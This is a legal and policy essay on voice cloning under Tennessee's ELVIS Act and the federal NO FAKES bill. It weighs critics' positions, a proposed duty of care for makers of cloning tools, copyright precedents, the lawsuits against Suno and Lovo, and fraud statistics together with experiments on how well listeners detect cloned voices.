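Impressionists, tribute bands and biographical films depend on imitating voices, and much of this imitation is harmless or valuable. Critics of the ELVIS Act therefore want the law to target a wrong beyond the imitation itself, such as a lie that costs someone money or an advertisement that uses a singer's reputation. Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet said new laws need to be "far more targeted at specific harms" in a Billboard article republished by Radio X as *Will Tennessee's New AI Voice Law Have Unintended Consequences* (2024).

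Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, gave two examples in the same article. A singer in an Elvis tribute band who sounds convincingly like Presley seems to fall within the Act, although he uses no AI and deceives nobody. Fishman thought he could also be liable himself for sending a friend an unflattering photograph of Presley that the estate disliked. The photograph is the weaker example because he would be sending it to one friend, not making it available to the public.

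NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill before it passed. Its *The Tennessee Legislature Could Make Posting Your Concert Pictures Illegal* urged the state to enforce existing law instead: "Fraud is already illegal as is deception." Some of its warnings were wrong, since the Act does not require people who brighten a photograph to add a disclaimer, and it protects a comedian's voice but not the comedian's jokes. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a leading authority on the right of publicity, offers better support for the broader point about existing law.

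In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk* (2024), Rothman called protecting voices "useful and uncontroversial", and thought Tennessee's common law probably protected them already. But she objected to expanding liability while weakening the exemptions. Because the exemptions depend on the First Amendment, she said, they in effect "don't exist" until a court rules on a particular use. A large studio can pay for that ruling more easily than someone who posts a parody. She also pointed out that people can already use trademark law, older publicity laws and other civil claims to stop harmful clones.

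Rothman also worries that, because property can be transferred, a performer could in theory sign away control of her own voice. She thought the 2024 amendments might reduce this danger, because they seem to require authorisation from the living individual, but she found the text unclear. She raised the same problem with the federal bill in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* (2025). Bennett replies that a licence under the bill would need written consent, a specific description of the intended use and a limited term. These safeguards would help, but a new performer with little bargaining power might still accept bad terms.

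The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, rejects the property approach more completely. It prefers targeted protection against "harmful misrepresentations" and argues that the original NO FAKES bill merely "federalized an image-licensing system". FIRE, a free-speech organisation, would keep publicity rights for openly commercial uses such as advertising and merchandise, and use fraud and defamation law against other harmful clones.

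These groups worry that a property right would let people suppress criticism. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points to Senator Peter Welch, who argued in committee that the NO FAKES Act was needed to stop an AI-generated advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint. Welch said the ad "was not satire". A politician who can decide which uses of her voice are legitimate has a strong incentive to reject her opponents' uses. Deceptive political clones can also do damage, so the example supports clearly limiting the rule rather than abandoning it.

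They defend tools on similar grounds. Software that copies a voice for a scam can also dub a film or narrate a book, and its maker cannot know every customer's purpose in advance. The Cato Institute warns that a company offering a tool to animate old photographs could face "ruinous liability" if a court decided the tool's main purpose was making unauthorised replicas. EFF's Katharine Trendacosta and Corynne McSherry, quoted in Reason, objected that the bill would make online services "take down and filter tools that might have been used". EFF's *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act (NO FAKES)* (2025) adds that the cost of complying would discourage smaller companies. Large AI developers can afford lawyers and filters, so their endorsement of the bill does not show that smaller companies could afford to comply.

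Trade groups are more willing to compromise. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video-game companies, complained that the bill failed to separate software built for harmful replicas from "innovative, multi-purpose, and otherwise legitimate tools" that customers might abuse. The think tank ITIF quotes this complaint in *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) but still wants Congress to pass the bill, with changes. The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, has moved further. In *Responses by Ben Sheffner to Questions from Senator Thom Tillis* (2024), it accepted that people should have a remedy if Congress created a replica right, provided the right had effective First Amendment protections. By June 2026 it was on Blackburn's list of endorsers.

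All of these critics accept that someone who uses a clone to commit fraud should be liable. That liability helps a victim only if someone finds the fraudster and recovers the money.

### A duty of care for toolmakers

At the hearing where Glazier and McBride supported the NO FAKES Act, Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, told senators about two of the organisation's members who had been fooled by voice scams (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). A member in New York got a call from someone who sounded like a grandson and said he had been in a car accident at college and needed $5,000. The grandparent went to the bank for the money and refused to believe a teller's warning that the call was a scam, because the voice was so clearly the grandson's. A member in Massachusetts, who had worked in law enforcement and intelligence for more than 60 years, was fooled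 by a copy of a nephew's voice.

As in the bond scam, the right of publicity would belong to the imitated relative, not to the person about to lose money. Brookman opened his testimony with seven kinds of solution. They included stronger enforcement agencies and clearer accountability rules for tools and platforms, but not a property right in one's voice.

The Consumer Federation of America, which represents nearly 250 consumer groups, makes a broader argument about responsibility. Its director of AI and privacy, Ben Winters, told a Senate committee in *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) that "individual vigilance is no longer a sufficient defense". He cited FBI figures showing that reported scam losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Those totals cover every kind of online scam, so they do not show how much of the increase came from voice cloning. Winters himself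 says AI made an existing problem worse. His argument about vigilance depends less on the totals than on cases like the one in New York, where even a direct warning did not work.

Brookman focuses on toolmakers because most scammers don't build their own software but use products that companies offer openly, often free or at very low cost. A fraudster may be anonymous and abroad, while the company has an address, customer records and a chance to act before a scam call takes place. But the company has little financial reason to act, because other people bear the loss. When Consumer Reports tested six cloning services, four let its researchers copy a voice from public recordings with no technical check that the speaker had agreed.

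Negligence law offers one way to turn this argument into a legal claim. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant fails to take reasonable care by omitting a precaution whose burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

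Suppose, using invented figures, that checking a speaker's consent costs $1 per clone and would prevent one $15,000 fraud in every 10,000 clones. The expected saving is $1.50 per clone, more than the check costs, so a company that skips it has failed to take reasonable care. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the related argument that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. For a scam call, that may well be the company, which could check consent once, rather than the many families who would otherwise have to doubt every call from a relative.

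Under this approach, a claimant would not have to prove that a cloning service knew about a particular fraudster. The claimant would instead have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that a reasonable company would have guarded against it. A general-purpose service, which Tennessee's tool clause may not reach, could therefore be at fault. The deceived person could also sue directly for the amount stolen.

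Courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for a crime that someone else chose to commit, and they usually restrict negligence claims over purely financial losses. A legislature could avoid both of these serious obstacles by creating a specific duty, but it would have to decide which precautions justified the burden on honest customers.

Consumer groups have focused more on petitioning regulators, who can act for many people with small losses. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) and law students at UCLA asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate the cloning company Speechify. They allege that it makes convincing impersonation "remarkably easy" and has almost no meaningful safeguards, which they call an unfair and deceptive business practice. More than 75,000 people had already backed a similar request covering the whole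 industry, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

Regulators may decline to act, though. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, for offering a tool that could produce unlimited fake reviews. The agency withdrew its order in December 2025. Winters describes the federal executive branch as unwilling to hold technology companies accountable, and his own organisation sued Meta in April 2026 over scam advertisements on Facebook. This is a good reason to let injured people sue as well, so that enforcement does not depend entirely on who runs the agency.

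Some consumer advocates consider publicity rights relevant to the public. Public Citizen, another consumer group, calls the ELVIS Act "an essential safeguard for artists, gig workers, and everyday users". Brookman distinguishes general-purpose products such as ChatGPT from specialised ones likely to serve mostly illegitimate purposes, and he puts voice impersonation in the second group. That distinction resembles the tool clause's "primary purpose" test, but his proposed precautions would apply to ordinary cloning services with many honest customers.

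### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a person should be able to forbid a harmless imitation. Much of the rest depends on legal and factual questions that courts, legislators or researchers could answer.

One question is what Tennessee's tool clause covers. Rothman thought it was likely to cover ordinary people using online tools as well as technology companies, although the knowledge requirement might limit it. If courts read it that broadly, critics are right to fear for legitimate software, and people who own the rights to a voice already have a strong claim against toolmakers. If the clause covers only products built around a named person, consumer advocates have a stronger case for a separate duty.

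Blackburn and Glazier present property in a voice as protection for the whole public. Whether it protects victims of scams and disinformation depends on who can sue, whether a private phone call counts as a forbidden use, and what a person without a marketable voice could recover. In a political fake, the impersonated candidate and the misled voters may differ greatly in their ability to use the right.

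The Constitution could limit both the property right and the alternatives to it. Bennett likens the property right to copyright, which restricts some expression without violating the First Amendment. FIRE thinks extending the property right beyond commercial uses threatens protected speech. The disagreement is greatest over clones that are neither advertisements nor frauds, such as a free song or a misleading political video.

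The case for a duty of care depends more than the others on whether toolmakers could prevent misuse. A company is not the cause of a loss if the precaution it skipped would have made no difference. A fraudster turned away by one service might use another, or download a model that no company monitors. Harm to honest users also matters, since a check that stops a few scams could exclude people with good reasons to clone a voice.

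Finally, the three groups disagree about how much other laws already cover. NetChoice and Rothman think existing law can deal with much of the harmful conduct, but a law that reaches the person who made a fraudulent call may not reach the company that supplied the software. The Speechify complaint asks regulators to close that gap with existing consumer protection statutes. If they can, toolmakers may face a duty to take precautions even without a new property right or negligence law.

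## Whether the Act reaches makers of cloning tools

The ELVIS Act's tool clause lets a person whose voice has been cloned sue the supplier of a tool even if no customer has misused it yet. No court appears to have interpreted the clause. It most naturally covers products built around a particular person's voice, such as a model sold as one singer's voice. It probably doesn't cover general-purpose cloning services, which a fraudster would need to imitate somebody's son or grandson.

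The easiest part to prove is that the defendant supplied something. As enacted, the clause applies to anyone who "distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available" an algorithm, software, a tool, a service or a device, so it covers both paid subscriptions and free downloads. A toolmaker is more likely to dispute the product's purpose, whose voice it produces and what the company knew.

### Primary purpose or function

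On a narrow reading, a court would consider the whole product and its main use. Customers use a service such as ElevenLabs to narrate books, dub videos and read articles aloud, and most of that work does not need a particular person's voice. A court could judge the main purpose from the product's design, its advertising and what customers do with it. The words "the primary purpose" suggest that a product has only one, so even a common secondary use would not be enough.

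A broad reading emphasizes "or function", because what the software does can differ from the purpose its maker intended. If a company intends its product for narrators but most customers use it to copy real people, a claimant could argue that copying real people is its primary function.

The result may depend on what counts as the tool. Suppose a company offers a library of 500 voices, one copied from an actor without her permission. The library as a whole is mainly for narration, but the actor's voice model produces only her voice. The clause lists "algorithm" and "software" as well as "service", which supports treating that one model as the tool. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a company selling one unauthorized voice could escape liability by adding 499 others.

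The tool's purpose does not have to be unlawful. A licensed model of a singer's voice and a pirated one both meet this part of the test, since both exist to produce her voice. Her consent matters only under the knowledge requirement.

### A particular, identifiable individual

On a narrow reading, the Act reaches a supplier only if the supplier can tell, when it offers the tool, whose voice the tool will produce. The supplier of a general-purpose cloning service cannot tell this until a customer uploads a sample.

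A claimant could answer that every sample comes from a particular person, so a service that copies Ann's voice and then Ben's produces a particular person's voice each time. The claimant could add that the Act defines a voice as a sound attributable to "a particular individual", and that the similar words in the tool clause may only repeat that definition.

The wording of the publication clause counts against this argument. That clause refers to "an individual's voice or likeness", while the tool clause adds the words "particular, identifiable". Courts usually assume that extra words have some effect, and these would exclude almost nothing if any uploaded voice were enough.

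The narrow reading can also exclude too much. In 2024 the BPI, which represents British record companies, threatened legal action against Jammable, a website that offered thousands of voice models, many named after famous singers. If the clause covered only tools that imitate one person, it would apply to an app with one singer's voice but not to a site with thousands. A court could easily avoid that result by applying Tennessee's general rule that singular words in statutes can include the plural, or by treating each voice model as a separate tool.

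### What the supplier has to know

The knowledge requirement concerns permission to make the voice available, not permission to make the tool. If a singer lets a studio build a model of her voice for private demos, and the studio then sells public access to it, her consent to the model is no defense, because she never agreed to her voice being made available to the public.

Under this wording, a toolmaker might argue that a singer with an album on sale has no case because she has already authorised someone to distribute her voice in the ordinary sense. A court would probably take "the voice" to mean the voice the tool produces, since otherwise the clause would not protect the recording artists who campaigned for it.

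A more important question is how specific the knowledge has to be. On a narrow reading, the supplier must know that a particular person did not authorise the use of her voice. On a broad reading, it is enough to know that some customers will publish voices without permission, which every cloning company knows. The narrow reading fits the text better, since the clause refers to authorisation by "the individual", meaning the person whose voice the tool produces. The phrase "was not authorized" also fits a fact already settled when the supplier offers the tool.

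A toolmaker can't necessarily protect itself by avoiding the facts, because American courts often treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. A complaint from a singer would also make it hard for the toolmaker to claim ignorance about her. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* sensibly advises AI companies to act swiftly once they learn of an unauthorised copy, and to limit marketing that might seem to support such copying. But a complaint proves only that the company knew. Ignoring it doesn't change a general-purpose service's primary purpose, so the singer may have to rely on another clause.

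A court could also take into account that violating the Act can be a crime, since courts tend to resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. However, it could also consider the Tennessee governor's office's statement that the law was needed to address "personalized" cloning models and services. "Personalized" could describe a model built around one person or a service that each customer adapts, so the statement supports both readings.

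### How the clause would apply to four products

The Act most clearly reaches a supplier that sells a model as the voice of one named singer. The model's name identifies whose voice it produces, and a supplier that never approached the singer knows it has no permission. A fan who gives the model away is as exposed to liability as a company that charges for it, because the clause requires no commercial purpose. The best defence would be an honest belief that the singer had agreed, for example because someone posing as her agent had sold the supplier a licence.

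A library voice copied from a real person but sold under a false name is a harder case. The false name should not matter much, since the Act defines a voice by whether people can identify its sound. But the claimant needs listeners who recognise her voice, and must persuade the court that her voice model, not the whole library, is the tool. What the company knew depends on how it got the recordings. A company that recorded the actor itself knows what she agreed to, but one that bought the recordings from a data broker may have believed the broker's assurances.

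To hold a general-purpose cloning service liable, a claimant would have to persuade the court to reject the narrow readings of both the purpose test and the words "particular, identifiable", and then show that the service knew about her voice. Many customers clone only their own voices, which makes it harder to describe the service as a tool for producing hers in particular.

Whether the Act reaches a downloadable model depends on what is in the file. Zyphra's free model ZONOS3-Mini copies the voice in whatever clip the user supplies, so it resembles a general-purpose service. If a hobbyist retrains such a model to sing only as Johnny Cash and posts the result, the new file is a tool for producing one person's voice. The hobbyist might not need to retrain the model, because ZONOS3-Mini represents a speaker as a list of 192 numbers. A list made from Cash's recordings has no obvious use except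 to make the model sound like him. Whether such a list counts as "software" or "other technology" would be a novel question.

Timing helps the developer of the original model, which released the file before the hobbyist did anything and so could not have known about the Cash version. If the developer keeps offering the original after learning of that version, a claimant could argue that it now has the required knowledge, but she would still have to show that the original model's primary purpose was to produce Cash's voice.

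| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model sold as one named singer | Covered if the supplier knows it lacks permission | Same |
| Library voice copied from a real person under a false name | Not covered if the whole library is the tool | Covered if listeners recognise the voice and the company knows it lacks permission |
| General-purpose cloning service | Not covered | Possibly covered, at least for voices it knows are unauthorised |
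| Downloadable model that copies any voice | Not covered | Possibly covered, but the developer's knowledge is hard to prove |
| Downloadable model of one person's voice | Covered if the supplier knows it lacks permission | Same |

### How copyright law treats tools with lawful uses

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases about whether makers of recording and sharing technology are liable for what their customers copy. In Sony v. Universal (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its owners taped television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that a seller of copying equipment is not liable if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses. The Court found that taping a programme to watch later was such a use. Sony's general knowledge that some buyers would infringe was not enough to make it liable.

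Grokster (2005) concerned two companies that distributed free file-sharing software. The film and music companies suing them presented evidence that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works. The software had lawful uses too, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and takes active steps to encourage it. The two companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts had shut down, and they earned more from advertising as use of their software grew. They had also made no effort to filter out copyrighted files, although the Court said failing to filter would not be enough by itself to make a company liable.

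The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 has a rule that looks more like Tennessee's. It bans supplying technology that breaks the digital locks on copyrighted works if the supplier primarily designed it to do so, if it has only limited commercially significant uses besides that, or if the supplier markets it for that purpose. The ban also covers a "component, or part" of a product. In 2004 a federal court in California used those words against 321 Studios, whose DVD-copying software had other functions, because one part of it existed only to get past the locks.

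The Supreme Court's latest decision on the subject is Cox v. Sony, from March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were sharing music illegally. A jury awarded $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement. The Supreme Court reversed that finding. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. A claimant can show that intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. A provider is not liable merely because it continues to serve a customer it knows is infringing.

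*Sony*, *Grokster* and *Cox* don't directly control a case under the tool clause, because they concern liability for a customer's wrong, while the clause makes the supplier liable for its own act of supplying. A toolmaker therefore can't escape the clause just by showing that its product has a substantial lawful use. A model of one singer's voice might be useful to a researcher or a parodist, but its primary function is to produce her voice.

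*Grokster* could still help a claimant prove purpose. If a company advertised its software with clips of celebrities without their consent, or taught users to find their recordings, a court could treat that as evidence of the product's purpose. But Tennessee did not copy the digital-lock law's separate rule on marketing, so a service that advertises celebrity cloning but mainly does something else might escape the tool clause. Tennessee also left out the phrase "component, or part", so a defendant could argue that the product should be judged as a whole. In reply, the claimant could point to the words "algorithm" and "software" in the Act.

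Copyright's tests also fit voices imperfectly because the same technical process can produce both lawful and unlawful clones. Congress could single out the function of a tool that breaks digital locks, but a tool that clones a consenting narrator's voice works the same way on the voice of someone who hasn't consented. Because a product's design often doesn't show whether the speaker gave permission, knowledge and the source of the recording matter more for voices than they did for Betamax.

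*Cox* may matter most in cases about general-purpose services. It interprets federal copyright law and does not bind a state court deciding a publicity claim, but judges have often borrowed copyright's reasoning when state law has no rule on helpers. A judge who followed *Cox* would excuse a cloning service that merely kept a customer it knew was infringing. Illinois's publicity statute, by contrast, makes helpers with actual knowledge liable. After *Cox*, a cloning service may therefore face more legal risk from a voice claim in Illinois than from a record company's copyright claim.

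Developers of downloadable models have less guidance. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), artists sued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California over a publicly released image generator. The judge let them pursue a claim that the developer had induced infringement by releasing a model built to facilitate it. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss and predates *Cox*. A musician could make a similar argument about a music model, but would now need stronger evidence that the developer meant people to infringe.

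### The claims against Suno

Two lawsuits against Suno, the song generator, could test these arguments. The newer one, brought by Presley's rights holders, is in the Northern District of California. According to Costa (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, the complaint relies on the Act's extension of liability to companies that supply tools. The complaint describes Presley's singing in detail, including his "warm velvety resonance", and alleges that Suno produced an Elvis-like vocal in October from lyrics that contained his name.

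Suno says its product is for making new music, that it does not trade on anyone's name or likeness, and that it blocks prompts that name artists. In the case brought by the musician Jason Isbell and others, Suno has argued that artists' names in prompts work as shorthand for a genre. The Presley complaint calls that argument "unequivocally false". No court has decided who is right.

Even if the Presley allegations are true, they fit the tool clause poorly. Suno makes songs of every kind, and few of its users are likely to want Presley every time. His rights holders might argue that the part of the model that responds to his name is itself a tool. That argument is harder to make than it would be against a voice library, because Suno's menu has no Elvis voice to select.

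The publication clause may give them a better claim because it has no primary-purpose test. They would have to show that Suno made Presley's voice available to the public and knew that nobody had authorised it. Suno could reply that it delivers each song to one customer, who decides whether to publish it. The commercial-use clause would require a closer link to advertising or selling, such as promotional clips that used a recognisable copy of Presley's voice.

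Presley's side has asked the court to order Suno to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets, and to hand over a full record of its training data, according to So. They also accuse Suno of infringing copyright in 859 works, including songs controlled by a second group of plaintiffs. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* puts the statutory damages sought in this suit and a parallel one over Eminem's songs at hundreds of millions of dollars. The ELVIS Act sets no statutory damages, so any such award would likely come under copyright law. Because the suit is in California, the first ruling on the tool clause could come from a judge whose interpretation would not bind Tennessee's courts.

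The earlier suit, *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), began in federal court in Massachusetts on August 31. Isbell, who lives in Tennessee, sued with David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle. Their complaint focuses on prompts that contain only a musician's name. It alleges that the prompt "buddy guy" produced a song called "Stone Blues in My Shoes", with vocals that evoked the blues singer's timbre and phrasing, and a picture of a suitcase by a kitchen door. The name of Calle, a saxophonist, allegedly produced two Latin jazz songs and images of a saxophone under palm trees.

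The plaintiffs say Suno built this capability before any user typed a prompt, so the claim concerns Suno's own conduct, not its customers'. If a court agreed, the plaintiffs would not need to prove secondary liability. They also say their case does not depend on Suno copying any recording or matching a musician's talent. They describe a musician's name as a "retrieval key" to attributes that Suno extracted from the musician's recordings during training.

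This theory works better under laws that protect names than under most of Tennessee's Act. The commercial-use clause covers names, but the publication and tool clauses do not. Both require a recognisable voice or likeness, though a photograph may also be enough under the tool clause. A song that shares a musician's genre and mood would not meet the Act's definition of a voice unless listeners could readily identify him in it.

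The complaint's Tennessee claim is correspondingly modest. It describes the Act as prohibiting unauthorised use "for commercial or advertising purposes". The plaintiffs discuss the tool clause separately, when addressing which claims the court could decide for a whole class of musicians, and acknowledge that it would add a primary-purpose and knowledge requirement "to the extent pled". To show commercial use, they point to Suno's paid subscriptions, its investor presentations, and marketers who promote its ability to evoke particular musicians.

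Suno moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the use of an artist's name to describe a style (Klein 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). The complaint quotes a Suno spokesperson who said the company does not use artist names as a category of training data and has filters that block them in prompts. The plaintiffs say they claim rights only in their own identities, not in any genre or style (Music Business Worldwide, *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*). Style and identity are hard to separate, because a description such as "quirky late-1980s alternative rock with folk-rock", which Suno allegedly produced while imitating Lowery's band Camper Van Beethoven, could also fit other bands.

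By November 30, 2026, the judge had denied dismissal, and The Chicks and 15 other artists had joined the suit, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026). The denial does not establish that Suno used anyone's identity. Judges can also deny motions to dismiss for procedural reasons, such as when the plaintiffs have filed a new complaint.

Earlier litigation against Suno provides little guidance on publicity law. MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV let independent artists pursue their copyright claims but dismissed a claim under Tennessee's consumer protection statute. The Illinois publicity claim in *Woulard v. Suno, Inc* (2025) could lead to a more relevant ruling.

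### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most useful ruling on a toolmaker's liability comes from a New York case about two voices that a company chose for its own library. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who found work through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. In July 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the Southern District of New York set out their allegations, which he had to assume were true at that stage.

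In October 2019 a Fiverr user called "tomlsg" asked Sage to record what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements. He told her the recordings would stay inside the company and would "not require rights of any sort". She received $400. The actors allege that "tomlsg" was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo. In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman delivered them for $1,200 after asking for and receiving a guarantee that nobody would use the scripts for anything else.

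The actors learned of the cloning from a podcast about the Hollywood strikes. To them, and to friends and colleagues, the narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The voice turned out to be "Kyle Snow", which Lovo sold as part of its subscription. The actors allege that it was the software's default voice and that customers may have used it in thousands of projects. Sage found that Lovo was selling a clone of her voice as "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played her real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors, which it later posted on YouTube.

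After a lawyer for the actors wrote to Lovo in August 2023, the company replied that Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman were fictitious characters, that it had permission to use the recordings, and that sales of the two voices were negligible. It also said it had removed both voices, but the actors allege that they remained available.

Lovo's main defence was that New York's statute did not protect living people from digital replicas. It argued that the state's separate 2021 law on replicas of dead performers implied this. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that the legislature did not need to mention living people in the new law because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait under the older sections. He saw no reason to treat a voice more narrowly than a picture, and thought that excluding clones would let companies appropriate people's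 identities freely.

He also rejected Lovo's argument about the false names. New York courts have dismissed claims over fictional characters who merely share some traits with a real person, but the actors alleged that Lovo had copied their entire voices. He wrote that letting Lovo escape by renaming them would create a "massive" loophole. To support their claim that people could recognise the voices, the actors had offered statements from professionals in their industry. Lovo's own advertising also helped them, because the company had boasted that its clones were "practically indistinguishable" from real voices.

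The statute covers only advertising and trade, but Lovo's promotional articles and customer tutorials were enough at this stage. The investor pitch also counted because Lovo had posted it publicly. The plaintiffs in *Isbell* now cite this part of the ruling to support their argument about Suno's investor presentations.

Oetken declined to dismiss the claims against Lovo as late. New York gives people one year to sue under the statute, usually from the first publication, and Lovo had begun using the voices years before the actors sued. But publishing something anew can start a new one-year period, and Lovo's software was still producing new speech in the actors' voices. The ruling matters for other people whose voices are cloned, because they may not discover a clone until long after a company starts selling it.

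The actors' contract claims also survived, since the chat messages recorded what Lovo had promised. A claim that Lovo had misled its customers survived as well. The company had told paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights to the speech they generated, but under New York law the subscribers could themselves be liable to the actors for using unauthorised voices.

Sage could continue with a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her original recording in presentations. The judge dismissed claims that the clones infringed copyright, because they imitated the actors without reproducing the recordings. He also dismissed claims over training the software, but allowed the actors to file a fuller explanation of how the training copied their work. He dismissed the trademark claims too. The fraud claims failed partly because New York limits fraud damages to what the victim lost.

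The actors may never collect much, because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court-appointed trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. On May 28, 2026, Oetken paused the lawsuit, less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The liabilities estimate evidently did not include a large award to the actors, who had proposed to represent everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission.

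The pause does not undo the 2025 ruling, but it may prevent an appeals court from reviewing it and a jury from deciding what a cloned voice is worth. The bankruptcy also shows that a small toolmaker can sell clones around the world and still have too little money to compensate the people it copied. If those people cannot collect from Lovo, they might have to sue its customers, many of whom may have believed the product was lawful.

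### Selling a voice and copying an upload

Lovo chose the actors, bought the recordings, gave the voices new names and advertised them. A company in that position knows whose voice it is selling and what that person agreed to. But when a fraudster uploads a clip of a stranger to a general-purpose service, the fraudster chooses the voice, and the service may know only that someone supplied a recording. It earns the same fee whether the voice is the customer's own or someone else's.

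This difference affects more than the tool clause. If Lovo had faced the same allegations under Tennessee law, the actors could have sued over its advertisements under the commercial-use clause. They could probably have sued under the publication clause as well, since any subscriber could generate speech in their voices. The tool clause would have given them a third claim if the court treated each voice model as a tool. The tool clause adds the most protection when nobody advertises or publishes a recording, such as when a hobbyist posts a model of a singer's voice for others to download.

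The other clauses are also harder to use against a company that clones voices from uploaded recordings. The service has not put the cloned person in an advertisement, and it may send the finished recording only to the customer. If the customer is a fraudster, the person whose voice was copied would then need to show that the service knew about the fraud and helped, under whatever secondary liability rule the state has.

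One company can be in both positions. In 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, along with authors and a publisher, sued ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware. They alleged that the company had copied audiobook recordings without permission and used them to create its stock voices "Bella" and "Adam". ElevenLabs is a general-purpose cloning service, but these claims concerned voices it offered to customers itself. The parties settled Vacker v. ElevenLabs before a court decided whether the company had misused the narrators' voices.

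Some products fall in between. A cloning service might let customers share uploaded voices with other users, promote the most popular ones and pay the uploader each time somebody uses one. The customer chose the voice, but the company displays it, earns money from it and is more likely to notice whose it is. If a singer complains and the company keeps her voice in its catalogue, her case begins to look more like the actors' case against Lovo. The company's position is much closer to Cox's if a fraudster keeps the clone in a private account and plays it once over the phone.

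## What the victims of a voice-clone scam can recover

A voice clone that a fraudster plays once over the phone usually leaves no recording, so the fraud is hard to count and hard to sue over. It makes up a very small part of officially reported fraud. The true amount is probably much larger, but nobody knows by how much.

### What the official figures count

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion. The center labelled 22,364 of these complaints "AI related", with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

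Investment scams caused about 70% of the AI-related losses, or $632 million. "Distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative or friend in trouble, caused just over $5 million.

The "AI related" label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so it covers scammers who used a chatbot to write messages as well as those who cloned a voice. It also misses victims who never suspected AI, and the FBI warns that many people do not realise how large a part it played. Callers impersonated grandchildren long before cloning software existed, and a victim has little chance of telling a clone from an actor in a short, tearful call. The report describes distress scams as using voice cloning but does not specify how many of the complaints behind the $5 million figure involved a clone.

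The bureau's categories make voice-clone scams even harder to find. Each complaint gets only one crime type. Calls from scammers posing as grandchildren go under "confidence/romance", which also covers fake online relationships and had $929 million in losses. If a fraudster clones a chief executive's voice to order a payment, the complaint may go under business email compromise instead.

People separately reported to the Federal Trade Commission that they lost about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, including $3.5 billion to imposter scams, in which someone pretends to be a trusted person or organisation. Business impersonators took nearly $1 billion of the imposter losses and government impersonators about $920 million. The agency's announcement gives no figure for fake relatives or cloned voices.

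These totals may overlap with the FBI's because the FTC's database collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. Reported losses are also only a fraction of actual losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, because many victims never report what happened.

### How often listeners accept a clone

Loss figures cannot show how often a clone works, because people who hang up lose nothing and have less reason to report the call. Experiments give a better idea. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The first was a real recording of a public figure, taken from an interview or podcast. The second was either another real recording of that person, a clone of their voice made with Cartesia's commercial software,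 or a recording of a different speaker of the same sex and a similar age and accent.

Listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59% of responses. They accepted a second real recording of the person in 69%, and a real recording of someone else in 26%. The 69% is the most important comparison for the clones because it shows how often listeners could match two real recordings of the same person, and the clones fell only ten percentage points short of it.

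*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service to copy the voices of 220 ordinary Americans rather than celebrities. When 304 listeners heard a clone and the real speaker, they judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

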